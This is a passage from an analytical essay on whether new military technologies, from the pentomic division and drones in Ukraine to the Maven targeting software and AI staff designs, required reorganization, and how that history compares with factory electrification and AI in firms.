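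Williams gives several reasons why the Army dropped the division. War games indicated that any use of nuclear weapons in battle would quickly escalate into a large exchange, which would cancel whatever a division had gained. The division had less conventional firepower than its predecessor and cost about 35 percent more per soldier. The radios of the time could not connect a commander with so many scattered units, and Byler adds that the Army had written its doctrine around equipment it had not yet developed. Few officers in the battle groups trained in nuclear tactics, so the troops mostly practiced for conventional war, which their division was badly designed to fight. None of these divisions ever went into battle, and General Paul Freeman, a former head of the Army's training command, later said, "Thank God we never had to go to war with it."

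The replacement had three brigade headquarters, each able to command whichever battalions a mission required. The Army called it the ROAD division and tested it in two newly formed divisions in 1962 before converting the others. The Army used this structure in Vietnam and kept it until the 1980s.

Kuo's dissertation *Military Magic* compares the pentomic division with its successor as part of a theory of harmful innovation, which also covers Britain's tank brigades. Kuo argues that a service is most likely to damage itself when its commitments grow while its resources shrink, because senior officers then gamble on a new capability and cut proven ones to pay for it. The pentomic division fits this theory well. The comparison with its successor is harder to interpret because the Army also had more money and soldiers in the early 1960s, which might have made even a mediocre design look better.

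### Future Combat Systems and the argument for waiting

The Army's next large gamble of this kind never reached the field. Future Combat Systems, which ran through most of the 2000s, was the most ambitious purchasing program in the Army's history, according to RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012). The Army planned to buy a complete brigade at once, with new vehicles, drones, robots and sensors on one wireless network, and to write a new doctrine while engineers developed the equipment. The combat vehicles were supposed to weigh less than 20 tons so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them. With less armor, they would rely on finding the enemy first to survive.

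RAND concluded that the two most important capabilities of the Army's Future Combat Systems program, fitting vehicles into the C-130 and supplying combat units with intelligence in real time, had the weakest technical foundations. Army planners had treated war games as proof that the concept worked, although the games were meant only to expose problems, and officials had promised so much in public that they found it hard to back down. The Army restructured the program twice, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan showed what roadside bombs did to light vehicles. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ended the program in 2009. In a statement reprinted in the Lexington Institute's *Future Combat System*, he objected that the vehicles did not adequately reflect the lessons of those wars. Some components survived in other programs. RAND still judged the Army's intent "largely correct", which leaves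 open whether a slower version would have worked.

In the War on the Rocks article *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025) uses both failures to argue that the Pentagon tends to reorganize too early. In Plummer's account, officials become convinced that a revolution is under way and redesign forces around a technology before it performs as advertised, and the changes take years to undo. Plummer therefore recommends that the defense secretary hold back proposals to reorganize the services around AI until the troops who use it trust it. Meanwhile, Plummer says, the Pentagon should modernize its computer systems, test AI against deliberate deception and run field experiments. AI could help with intelligence analysis, logistics and administration immediately, without any new units.

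The United States kept thousands of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe for decades, although Plummer writes that it soon abandoned their use. It did abandon a type of army division that depended on them. Plummer also lists only reorganizations that went wrong, and examples such as the French army of 1940 and the Royal Navy's carriers would support the opposite advice.

Hundley offers the stronger support for Plummer, having found that in most past revolutions armed forces kept their old units until the new ones had proved themselves in battle, and treated the new ones as additions. Waiting has a drawback, however, if experiments merely put the new tool into existing routines. On Langley, a trial that kept the old deck procedures would have suggested that six planes in the air was the limit. Wilcox and Pfaff similarly warn that generative AI will remain underused if the Army employs it only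 to speed up existing processes. For experiments to suggest changes in doctrine, as Plummer wants, they would have to change the work along with the tool.

### How historians choose their cases

A fair test of whether new weapons require reorganization to bring large gains would start with all those that brought such gains and count how many of the forces that adopted them had reorganized. Lists of military revolutions do not allow this because, under definitions like Krepinevich's, they leave out fighter jets and converted rifles. These omissions make reorganization look more necessary than it was.

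Studies of military innovation also tend to leave out reorganizations that did harm, which makes reorganization look safer. In a 2006 review, Adam Grissom found that scholars had studied only reforms that improved effectiveness. Stephen Rosen looked for harmful innovations by the American military for *Winning the Next War* (1991) and reported no clear-cut case, only failures to innovate. Kuo's work suggests that the pentomic division was a harmful innovation.

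Hundley includes failures, many of which had nothing to do with organization. The nuclear-powered aircraft of the 1950s had an engine too heavy to be practical. Electromagnetic guns fired projectiles at very high speed but wore out parts of their barrels, sometimes after a single shot. New units or doctrine could not have fixed either problem, so reorganization can be the main source of gains only for weapons that work.

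In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that the way an army employs its forces matters more than its numbers or technology. By 1918, he says, armies had worked out how to survive modern firepower. Attackers used cover and the methods of the reorganized British platoon and the German assault troops, and defenders placed their troops in depth and held reserves. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. Better weapons have since made exposed troops much easier to kill, but they have made far less difference against armies that master the system.

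Biddle supports this with statistics, simulations and three battles that differ in technology and numbers. In March 1918 German infantry broke through British lines with hardly any tanks. In July 1944 three British armored divisions attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, and stalled against a deep defense. In 1991 American tanks destroyed Iraqi units with few losses, but the Iraqis had prepared their positions badly and failed to post adequate lookouts. When Biddle reran one of the 1991 battles in a computer simulation without the Iraqi mistakes, the same American equipment suffered much heavier losses.

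Biddle's theory supports part of the premise, because it makes a weapon's value depend on the force that uses it. But it does not imply that each new weapon requires a new organization. On his account, the best methods have changed little since 1918, and losing armies have mostly failed to master them. He argues that skill and doctrine matter more than the number and type of units. The theory also explains what was wrong with Future Combat Systems, since a light vehicle that depends on seeing the enemy first is vulnerable to an enemy who hides well. Biddle limits his claim to land warfare. Ships and aircraft have much less cover, and technical differences matter more at sea and in the air, as the MiG-15 showed.

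### When a new weapon leads to reorganization

A new weapon is most likely to change an organization when the old unit holds it back. Tanks could move faster than the infantry they accompanied, and planes on the carrier Langley had to wait for the elevator. The jet fighter was not held back, because everything around it was already set up for fast, single-pilot aircraft. The horse-drawn army falls between these cases. Trucks improved its supply columns immediately, but the larger gain came only when the rest of the division moved at the same speed.

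Armed forces also need a reason to bear the disruption. Hundley argues that inventions seldom lead to new doctrine and units unless there is a military problem that existing methods cannot solve. Colonial armies were winning, so they had no reason to rethink how infantry should fight. The British army at home also associated machine guns with the slaughter of Africans and thought them unfit for a war between gentlemen. Hundley's conditions for success therefore include senior officers with traditional careers who will sponsor the new approach, and a path to promotion for the junior officers who practice it.

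Those conditions explain why a force reorganizes, and the pentomic division met most of them. It had a pressing problem and a chief of staff's support, but it lacked working equipment and a chance to fail on a small scale. The US Army converted its infantry and airborne divisions wholesale, before it had the radios the design required. In 1940, by contrast, Germany had ten panzer divisions out of about 150, and most of the others still marched on foot with horse-drawn guns, so a failure of the panzer design would have affected only a small part of its army.

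## Drones and AI in armed forces since 2022

Ukraine has reorganized around drones during a war, so its drone units are being tested in battle, as the pentomic division never was. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukrainian units flew small drones, many of them bought in shops, mainly to find targets and correct artillery fire. Navies first used aircraft the same way, as spotters for battleships. Ukrainian crews soon began dropping grenades, and from 2023 they flew large numbers of first-person-view drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. Some of these use AI to stay locked on a target when jamming cuts the radio link, but people still pilot most of them. The war is therefore better evidence of how armies absorb a new weapon than of what AI can do alone.

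### Drone forces in Ukraine and Russia

In February 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate branch of the armed forces for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. It includes brigades built around drones, such as the 411th Separate Unmanned Systems Brigade. Ordinary ground brigades kept their own drone companies and battalions. In 2024 the US Army opposed a proposal in Congress for a separate drone corps because it wanted every kind of unit to learn to use drones.

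According to Radio Svoboda's *Сили безпілотних систем* ("Unmanned Systems Forces"), the Ukrainian branch has 2.5% of the armed forces' personnel and accounts for 35% of hits on enemy targets. Its share of hits is 14 times its share of personnel, but this comparison makes the branch look more effective than it is. The other 97.5% includes medics, drivers and instructors, as well as infantry, whose positions Russian soldiers can attack only by exposing themselves.

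ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives the Ukrainian defense ministry's count of 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026, about 1,000 a day. The monthly figure peaked at nearly 34,000 in March and has shown no upward trend since, perhaps because Russian troops adapted or because fewer of them came within reach. Meanwhile, Ukraine's specialist drone branch has become more productive. It reported 2,699 Russian infantry killed or wounded in the first five days of October, up 39.7% on September. At that pace it would account for about half of the ministry's October total. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone Forces Break Their Own Record* reported that the branch hit a record 751 soldiers on 5 November. Its previous daily record, 637, was already comparable to a battalion, according to The New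 Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s drone forces report record Russian losses* (2026).

These are one side's figures, though the method behind them is stricter than usual. Officials count a hit only if there is video of it in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and a government technology agency has verified it. The branch's commander, Robert Brovdi, therefore told Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*, that the true toll is higher. He may be right, but the method probably exaggerates the drones' share of the total, because drones film their own attacks, unlike artillery shells. Units also earn points for verified hits that they can exchange for new equipment, which gives them a reason to document everything.

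The same problem affects claims about drones' share of the fighting. In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, said that drones accounted for more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but many strikes cause no loss. In early 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defense institute, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed, and that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. If Fedorov's figure and the new branch's 35% are both roughly right, drone crews in other units carry out most of the strikes.

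Russia has copied much of this. In 2024 it set up Rubikon, a drone organization that hunts Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles, and in late 2025 announced that it had formed its own Unmanned Systems Forces. It also sends wheeled and tracked robots to the front, mostly to carry supplies. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones had hit over 3,000 of these robots by mid-September, including more than 500 in August. A robot on a supply run directly replaces a driver, and both armies use many of them inside organizations they have otherwise rebuilt.

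Infantry units have changed more than the supply columns. Drones can find and attack a group of soldiers or vehicles many kilometers behind the front, so both armies have spread out. By 2025 many Ukrainian positions held two or three soldiers and were hundreds of meters apart, with drones watching the gaps. Russian infantry responded by advancing in equally small groups that tried to slip through. Ukraine was also short of infantry and would have had to hold its line thinly even without drones, much as Britain relied on light machine guns in 1918 when it was short of men.

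Some scholars deny that any of this is a revolution. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022) argues that drones did well in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh mainly against opponents with weak or badly used air defenses. Biddle, whose theory holds that methods matter more than weapons, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that tank losses in Ukraine were heavy but not unusual, since Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year. He also wrote that attacks in Ukraine had succeeded against thin defenses and failed against deep ones, as they had since 1918.

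Both arguments were made before drones became the main cause of casualties. The 2022 article dealt largely with drones big enough to be worth an air-defense missile, so little of it applies to cheap drones used by the tens of thousands. Biddle's case has held up better, because dispersal and cover still keep soldiers alive and neither army has achieved a decisive breakthrough with drones. Whether that rules out a revolution depends on the definition. Massed armored assault was a core skill of both armies in 2022 and has since become close to suicidal, which would meet Hundley's definition. Krepinevich's requires a large jump in effectiveness, and the two armies adopted the same weapon within months of each other, mostly canceling out each other's gains.

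### The crew of an unmanned aircraft

The US Air Force put large drones into an organization built for crewed aircraft, and operating them still took many people. By its 2011 figures, it took 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours, 180 for the larger Reaper and about 300 for the Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone. An F-16 mission needed fewer than 100, though the comparison is uneven because a fighter lands after a few hours. Shifts of pilots and sensor operators flew each drone from the ground, mechanics and launch crews kept it going, and analysts watched the video.

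At that rate, keeping 100 Reapers in the air around the clock would take 18,000 people. An air force could not field thousands of drones if each needed that many people, however cheap the aircraft were.

The Air Force was slow to adopt remotely piloted aircraft. *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes this to a leadership culture centered on pilots. In 2024 the service greatly increased funding for the program, under which it hopes to field thousands of cheaper autonomous aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. The plan adds robots to the existing squadron, which is how most successful forces have started, but it makes the number of robots in a battle depend on how many a pilot can direct.

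### Scale against quality

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report, argues for going much further. One of its four competitions is quantity against quality. In the example set out in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as effective as an enemy aircraft, lose to 950 cheap ones.

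The result comes from equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. Suppose each side loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. With A aircraft on one side and B on the other, and kill rates a and b for each aircraft:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² and bB² shrink at exactly the same speed, since both fall at the rate 2abAB. Whichever is larger at the start will still be above zero when the other runs out. Strength therefore rises in proportion to quality but with the square of numbers. As *Drones and the Changing Character of War* puts the intuition, a force twice as large used to be twice as powerful and became four times as powerful. In RAND's example:

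- 300 aircraft, each nine times as effective: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- 950 cheap aircraft: 950² = 902,500

The difference is 92,500, whose square root is about 304, so the side with cheap aircraft wins with about 304 left, having lost about 646. It would have drawn with 900, because a ninefold advantage in quality cancels a threefold advantage in numbers. The superior fighters shoot down only about two enemies for each of their own losses. They would shoot down nine for each loss only while the two sides were equal in number.

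The square law applies under demanding conditions. Every aircraft must be able to find and fire at any enemy from the start, and must switch immediately to a new target when one goes down. No two aircraft can waste shots on the same target. Kill rates must stay constant, so no aircraft can run out of missiles, and neither side can retreat or bring up reserves. The model also does not account for chance, which could change the outcome when the margin is as narrow as 950 against a break-even of 900.

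If the aircraft instead fight separate duels, the larger force cannot concentrate several aircraft on one opponent, and strength rises only in direct proportion to numbers. Under Lanchester's linear law, which describes this case, the 300 fighters have a strength of 2,700 against 950 and win after losing about 106. The cheap force's victory therefore depends on whether its aircraft can find the enemy and attack together, which requires suitable sensors, communications and doctrine. Missile combat may fit neither law. A third set of equations, by the American naval officer Wayne Hughes, treats it as an exchange of salvos in which the defender shoots down some of the missiles.

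The ninefold figure comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. RAND's researchers treat it as about the most one side can achieve against a capable rival. A threefold American superiority in numbers would have offset it. That fits the equation, but the jets also lacked fuel and trained pilots, and American fighters often caught them during takeoff or landing.

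RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 cheap aircraft would cost as much as about 202 expensive ones, or two-thirds of the price of the opposing force of 300. However, the ratio compares a robot with a crewed jet, while the 300 aircraft in the example are also robots and would be cheaper without a cockpit. The larger force would still cost less overall as long as the ratio stayed above about 3.2. Defenders on the ground have a similar problem. The EurAsian Times notes that they often use Patriot interceptors, at around $4 million each, to shoot down mass-produced Shahed drones that cost a tiny fraction of that.

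RAND's analysis matters to the reorganization argument mainly because it describes how differently an air force would treat such aircraft. Because no pilots need to train on them, the service could store autonomous aircraft for years and test them occasionally, like missiles. Commanders would have to accept losing hundreds of them, and buyers would have to resist adding expensive features. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, likewise describes a style of warfare in which each machine is just good enough to do its part. An air force that bought 950 cheap aircraft and gave each one the support crew of a Reaper would waste money on support.

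### Maven and the targeting cell of 20

Drones are the visible part of the change, but armed forces have put AI mainly into headquarters, where for some time it changed little. An essay from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied Krepinevich's four elements to AI and found new technology and some new systems in the United States and China, but hardly any new concepts and no change in military organization.

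People now cite the Maven Smart System as the example against this view. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the software with the Pentagon and a group of companies. Maven gathers satellite images and other sensor data, and its algorithms mark possible targets for an analyst to check. It then passes each request to fire through the chain of command to a firing unit and stores the damage assessment. Soldiers used to do most of this by hand, with separate systems and requests.

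The published source of the best-known claim about it is another CSET study, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Probasco wrote that the corps had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. If that holds in general, it is a hundredfold reduction in staff.

The evidence for this claim is thin. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023, but the paper gives no source for the comparison and does not define "performance", which could mean targets per day, speed or accuracy. The corps achieved its result in exercises, where units fired at practice targets, while the 2003 cell worked in a war. It is also unclear who is counted in each total. At least 21 companies helped build Maven, and their engineers worked beside the soldiers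 during exercises. If the 2,000 includes everyone who supported the 2003 cell and the 20 leaves out the engineers, the true ratio is much smaller.

The corps next aims to work faster. Army leaders hope that firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. For a team of 20, that is one decision per person every 72 seconds, which leaves little time to catch a mistake before it causes an accident. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's own analysts. Soldiers sometimes switched off an algorithm when they noticed it getting worse, for instance when the weather changed.

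Maven's largest use so far was in the 2026 war with Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and that the Pentagon and Palantir, the main software contractor, declined to discuss Maven's performance. The first day's targets included a school in a building that had once belonged to a military complex. Iran said 168 children died there. The number of strikes and the school strike don't show what Maven contributed, because a strike also needs aircraft, munitions and people to approve it, and nobody has published the staffing of the targeting cells.

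Accounts differ on how far Maven changed the work. Drew Cukor, its founding chief, wrote in *I helped build the Pentagon's AI transformation* (Cukor, 2026) that it succeeded because workflows were "dismantled, not augmented". Cukor now runs a firm that sells AI transformation. Probasco, by contrast, found that the software suited the corps's standard procedures and followed accepted Army doctrine on decisions. Both may be partly right. The steps for approving a strike stayed the same, but within the software there was little boundary left between intelligence staff, who find targets, and operations staff, who attack them. That caused friction, partly because money meant for intelligence analysis went to the artillery. The corps also revised the software and its own routines together, in 90-day cycles that ended in exercises. In this respect, Maven looks more like Langley's deck drills than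 the Army's Future Combat Systems.

### Redesigning the staff on paper

Maven shrank one cell, while *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer 2025), a CSIS study, examines how a whole headquarters should be organized once AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps, can draft plans and estimates. A modern staff still has separate sections for functions such as personnel, intelligence, operations and supply, an arrangement similar to Napoleon's. Headquarters have grown as each new kind of information required more people to handle it, and large ones are easy to find and hit. Russian command posts in Ukraine suffered heavy losses for this reason. Military Strategy Magazine also describes pressure on the Army to spread out command posts so that they survive and to make decisions faster.

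The study compares three designs:

- **The Networked Staff** keeps the existing sections but makes them smaller and gives each an AI agent. The intelligence agent's forecast of enemy moves goes straight to the artillery agent, which checks possible targets against the ammunition available, and people review the results. The design breaks down if the links between agents fail.
- **The Relational Staff** replaces the sections with competing teams of agents, each of which can run a full planning cycle in seconds. One team might plan a defense of an area and another a preemptive attack, and the commander chooses. It depends heavily on a commander who knows what to ask.
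- **The Adaptive Staff** organizes people around planning, execution and assessment. A small staff works through a planning agent, other agents test its plans against supplies and enemy movements, and the results go back into the next version.

Jensen and Strohmeyer tested each design against a blockade, a missile bombardment and an invasion of Taiwan, three operations drawn from Chinese military doctrine. The Adaptive Staff performed best in all three.

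ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, however, judged the designs. Three workshops of experienced officers helped to develop and criticize them, but no real staff used any of them to plan an operation against a clock or an opponent. The models scored only descriptions, and a design that promises constant feedback may simply read better than one described as brittle. The three models were also trained on much the same text, so their scores are not independent. Jensen warned in *AI is about to reshape command structures*, in Defense One, that such models contain more knowledge of pop culture than of war. Jensen and Strohmeyer also disclose on the study's summary page, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, that the Pentagon's AI office supported the work and that Strohmeyer works for the AI company Scale AI. The study is useful as a list of designs to try, and its first recommendation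 is a multiyear program of experiments.

RAND's researchers expect headquarters and forward units to keep sharing command, rather than give it to a single AI general or to swarms that decide everything for themselves, because each knows things the other does not and faster thinking does not remove that difference. If the researchers are right, AI will shrink staffs more than it will flatten the chain of command.

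### Scoring officers' jobs one by one

*How AI Will Transform the Army Workforce*, a study by the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, starts from existing jobs. It matched 131 Army officer specialties to their closest civilian occupations and used a civilian list of work activities to estimate how much of each officer's workload current AI could affect. Civilian exposure scores use the same method. The estimate was highest for family doctors at 64%, about 50% for Army lawyers, and lowest for infantry officers at 25%.

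SCSP then asked officers in combat specialties how their work changes in war. The infantry score rose from 25% to 33% and the artillery score from 33% to 40%. Gathering information and identifying objects become far more important in war, and SCSP argues that many wartime tasks are simpler than in peacetime and therefore easier for AI. The wartime scores are based on answers from eight infantry officers and two artillery officers, recruited through LinkedIn, and SCSP calls its results a hypothesis.

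Such scores can help the Army decide which officers to train first, or where AI might relieve company commanders who work more than 12 hours a day. The Army cannot use them to decide how many companies a battalion should have, or whether a commander needs a staff of 20 or 200, because they cover only existing jobs. In an earlier essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the reserve officer Jim Perkins went a little further. He wanted the services to automate routine specialties, retrain the people in them and create new jobs such as drone operator, but he too planned one specialty at a time.

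Studies like CSIS's start from the unit's purpose, so they can propose posts that nobody holds today. But their designs have no record of performance, whereas SCSP at least began with work that officers do. Ukraine's figures come from real units in combat, but they cannot isolate the effect of the new organization because no Ukrainian brigade fought the same battles without drones.

The approaches can give very different results for the infantry. SCSP ranks infantry officers as the least affected of all 131 specialties, which may well be true for paperwork, training and patrols. Yet in Ukraine the infantry has changed as much as any part of the army. It now consists of scattered groups of two or three soldiers who depend on drone crews for reconnaissance, firepower and often food. Most of that change came from machines that other people operate, so a list of the infantry officer's own tasks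 would not capture it.

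## Whether the military pattern carries over to AI in the economy

Tanks, carriers and drones gave armed forces a reason to reorganize the units that used them. AI will give an insurer or a carmaker a similar reason only if it resembles those weapons in the ways that led to reorganization, and if firms respond to new technology roughly as armies do. Ding and Dafoe compare AI with electricity, which navies came to use in nearly everything they owned. If the comparison is right, even AI's military effects should differ from those of a new weapon.

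### Electricity in armed forces

Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to affect armed forces broadly, because it improves many systems instead of creating one new weapon. They expect those effects to come late, since each use needs its own inventions, training and organizational changes. They also expect part of the benefit to reach armed forces indirectly, as civilian factories become more productive. They therefore expect armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology to gain most.

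Electricity fits the first of these expectations well. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s predicted electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Navies instead got searchlights, telegraphs, radio and electric instruments that let one officer aim and fire all of a ship's heavy guns together. By 1914 about half the British battle fleet had this last system.

The evidence for delay is patchier. The British fleet had radio in 1900, while Germany did not give its air force a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. But Ding and Dafoe trace only two electrical innovations, and for the second they compare the electric firing of naval guns with an electrically driven machine gun of the Vietnam War, which is a different invention. The American navy's experience with radio is more informative. It could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it a normal part of operations, because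 senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. Radio let headquarters give orders to captains who had previously had full command of their ships when out of contact with land.

To test the role of civilian industry, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain and Russia around the First World War. Britain had a large electrical industry, and during the war its codebreakers read German naval and diplomatic messages. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 output of electricity per person until 1930. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their radio traffic properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders, and the Germans took about 100,000 prisoners.

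The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than any other customer, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical company of its own. When the war cut off foreign transformers and measuring instruments, Russian factories could not make them.

Russia was also poorer than Britain overall, which might explain the gap in electrical communications without any special role for the electrical industry. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, a demanding new weapon of the same period that needed only a narrow group of specialists. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war. They judge the best Russian types equal to foreign ones, and Russian submarines fought effectively in the Black Sea. The gap with Britain was smaller than in electrical communications,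 which supports their explanation. Still, this is a single pair of countries, and Britain had several times as many submarines. Russian submarines also depended on German engines, so Russia's weak industrial base was a handicap there too.

If Ding and Dafoe are right, the usual military examples are less relevant to AI than they appear. Militaries had an obvious unit to rebuild around the tank and the carrier, but they had none for electricity, and the changes it brought were scattered. In 1899, for instance, Congress merged the American navy's engineers into its regular officer corps, on the principle that every naval officer should know some engineering. If AI spreads in the same way, much of the reorganization will consist of small changes that hardly show on an organization chart.

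### How factories electrified

Factories show more clearly why the benefits of electricity took so long to arrive. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' writings from the time to reconstruct the change.

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

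Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first they just replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but nothing on the factory floor had changed. For plants that used a lot of power, steam was usually still cheaper unless they were near a source like that dam.

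From the early 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric ran its works at Schenectady, New York, with 43 motors. One department could now work at night without turning the shafts in the others. Plants that made this change typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel was at most about 3% of the cost of making a product, so the change saved less than 1% of the total cost.

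The last step was unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. It often took five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines in a group, because each motor had to meet its machine's peak demand, and most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. It was worthwhile because it removed the shafts. Managers could put machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space where the belts had been, and add or move a machine without stopping the rest. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, summarized reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Many had raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Satisfied customers are the most likely to send in such reports, but even a quarter of that gain would have been worth far more than the fuel.

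Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine, became the most common arrangement only in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American manufacturing output per unit of capital and labor grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions.

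Some plants reported large gains about twenty years before the national figures improved. Engineers knew how to build the better factory fairly early, and most of the delay came from how slowly such factories spread. Owners would not scrap a plant that still worked. In 1901 toolmakers built few machines designed to connect directly to a motor, and cheap electricity from utilities became widely available only after about 1914.

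David and Wright stress that electricity was not the only cause of the surge. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Firms therefore had a strong reason to use labor better, and in the 1920s they had money to invest in new plants.

Britain shows how much such conditions matter. By the end of the 1930s its factories used electricity about as widely as American ones. Yet on a comparable measure, productivity growth in British manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to management and schooling, since American employers could hire from a growing number of high school graduates who adjusted easily to new routines. Britain had also lost export markets and kept its currency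 overvalued in the 1920s, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of organization.

Electrification is also an example that favors the case for reorganization. According to Devine, factories had switched from water wheels to steam engines without a comparable change in layout, because the engine turned the same kind of shaft. Economists class steam as a general-purpose technology too, so such technologies do not always lead firms to redesign the workplace. Electric motors did because manufacturers could put exactly as much power as they needed wherever they needed it. Firms can likewise apply AI to almost any step of office work, which is a reason to expect its effect to be more like the motor's than the steam engine's.

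### Where firms differ from armies

Armies want to be stronger than particular enemies. When both sides adopt a weapon, as Russia and Ukraine did with drones, their gains can largely cancel out. Firms also copy each other, but if every firm in an industry becomes more productive, the industry still produces more and customers usually get lower prices. So a reorganization that brings an army no lasting advantage could still make an economy much richer.

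The size of an army is also largely a political decision. Congress authorizes the number of personnel in each American service every year, and a service that needs fewer clerks can move the surplus ones to other jobs. A firm can dismiss them, and probably will unless lower costs bring in enough new business to keep them occupied.

Devine's figures imply that output in American factories rose by 41% between 1909 and 1919, when group drive was still a major arrangement, and that hours worked rose by 25%. Between 1919 and 1929, as unit drive spread, output rose by 64% but hours fell by 5%. The war and the end of mass immigration also affected these numbers, so they do not isolate the effect of redesign, but they do show that a reorganizing industry can grow very fast without needing more labor. Military history is therefore a poor guide to how many jobs AI will eliminate, even if it correctly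 shows where the gains come from.

Armies also discover their mistakes less often than firms do, because years can pass between wars. The US Army adopted and abandoned the pentomic division without using it in battle. Ding and Dafoe note that the units of an army share a mission and a single main source of money, so a badly organized regiment does not go bankrupt. A firm learns within months whether customers will pay for what it does, and a competitor may replace it if they won't. This should make firms reorganize faster than peacetime armies. Ukraine, whose units face the enemy every day, ordered a separate drone branch two years after the Russian invasion.

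Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives another reason to expect AI to work differently in war and in the economy. Lindsay treats current AI as a tool for prediction, broadly meaning filling in missing information. As AI makes prediction easier, data becomes more valuable, and so does judgment about what to predict and how to use the answer. A forecasting system can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. Organizations supply data and judgment through stable institutions, such as common technical standards, laws and accepted ways of settling disagreements. Most commerce takes place within such institutions, but in war they are weak or missing, and the enemy tries to distort the available data.

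Lindsay supports this with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for tasks that suit machine learning, such as plentiful examples to learn from, clear goals and a problem that does not change quickly. Lindsay finds that only one, tolerance for error, looks easier to meet in war, and even that one does not in a hostage rescue. The best military uses should therefore be in jobs that resemble civilian office work, such as logistics, recruitment or medicine. Lindsay also expects AI to make armies depend more on people, because somebody has to keep the data usable, repair the systems and decide when to ignore them.

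Part of Lindsay's argument is out of date, because AI agents now make many of the small judgments it reserved for people. The case that AI will replace whole workers depends largely on how many of those judgments it can take over. American forces also relied on Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, though a targeting cell, with its fixed steps and standard requests, is one of the more office-like parts of a war. But the point about institutions weakens the military analogy, because an ordinary company usually has better data than an army in combat, and steadier goals. AI may therefore be able to take over a whole job in a company even if it cannot do so in a battalion, in which case its limits in armies would be misleading evidence about companies.

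### What limits the speed of change

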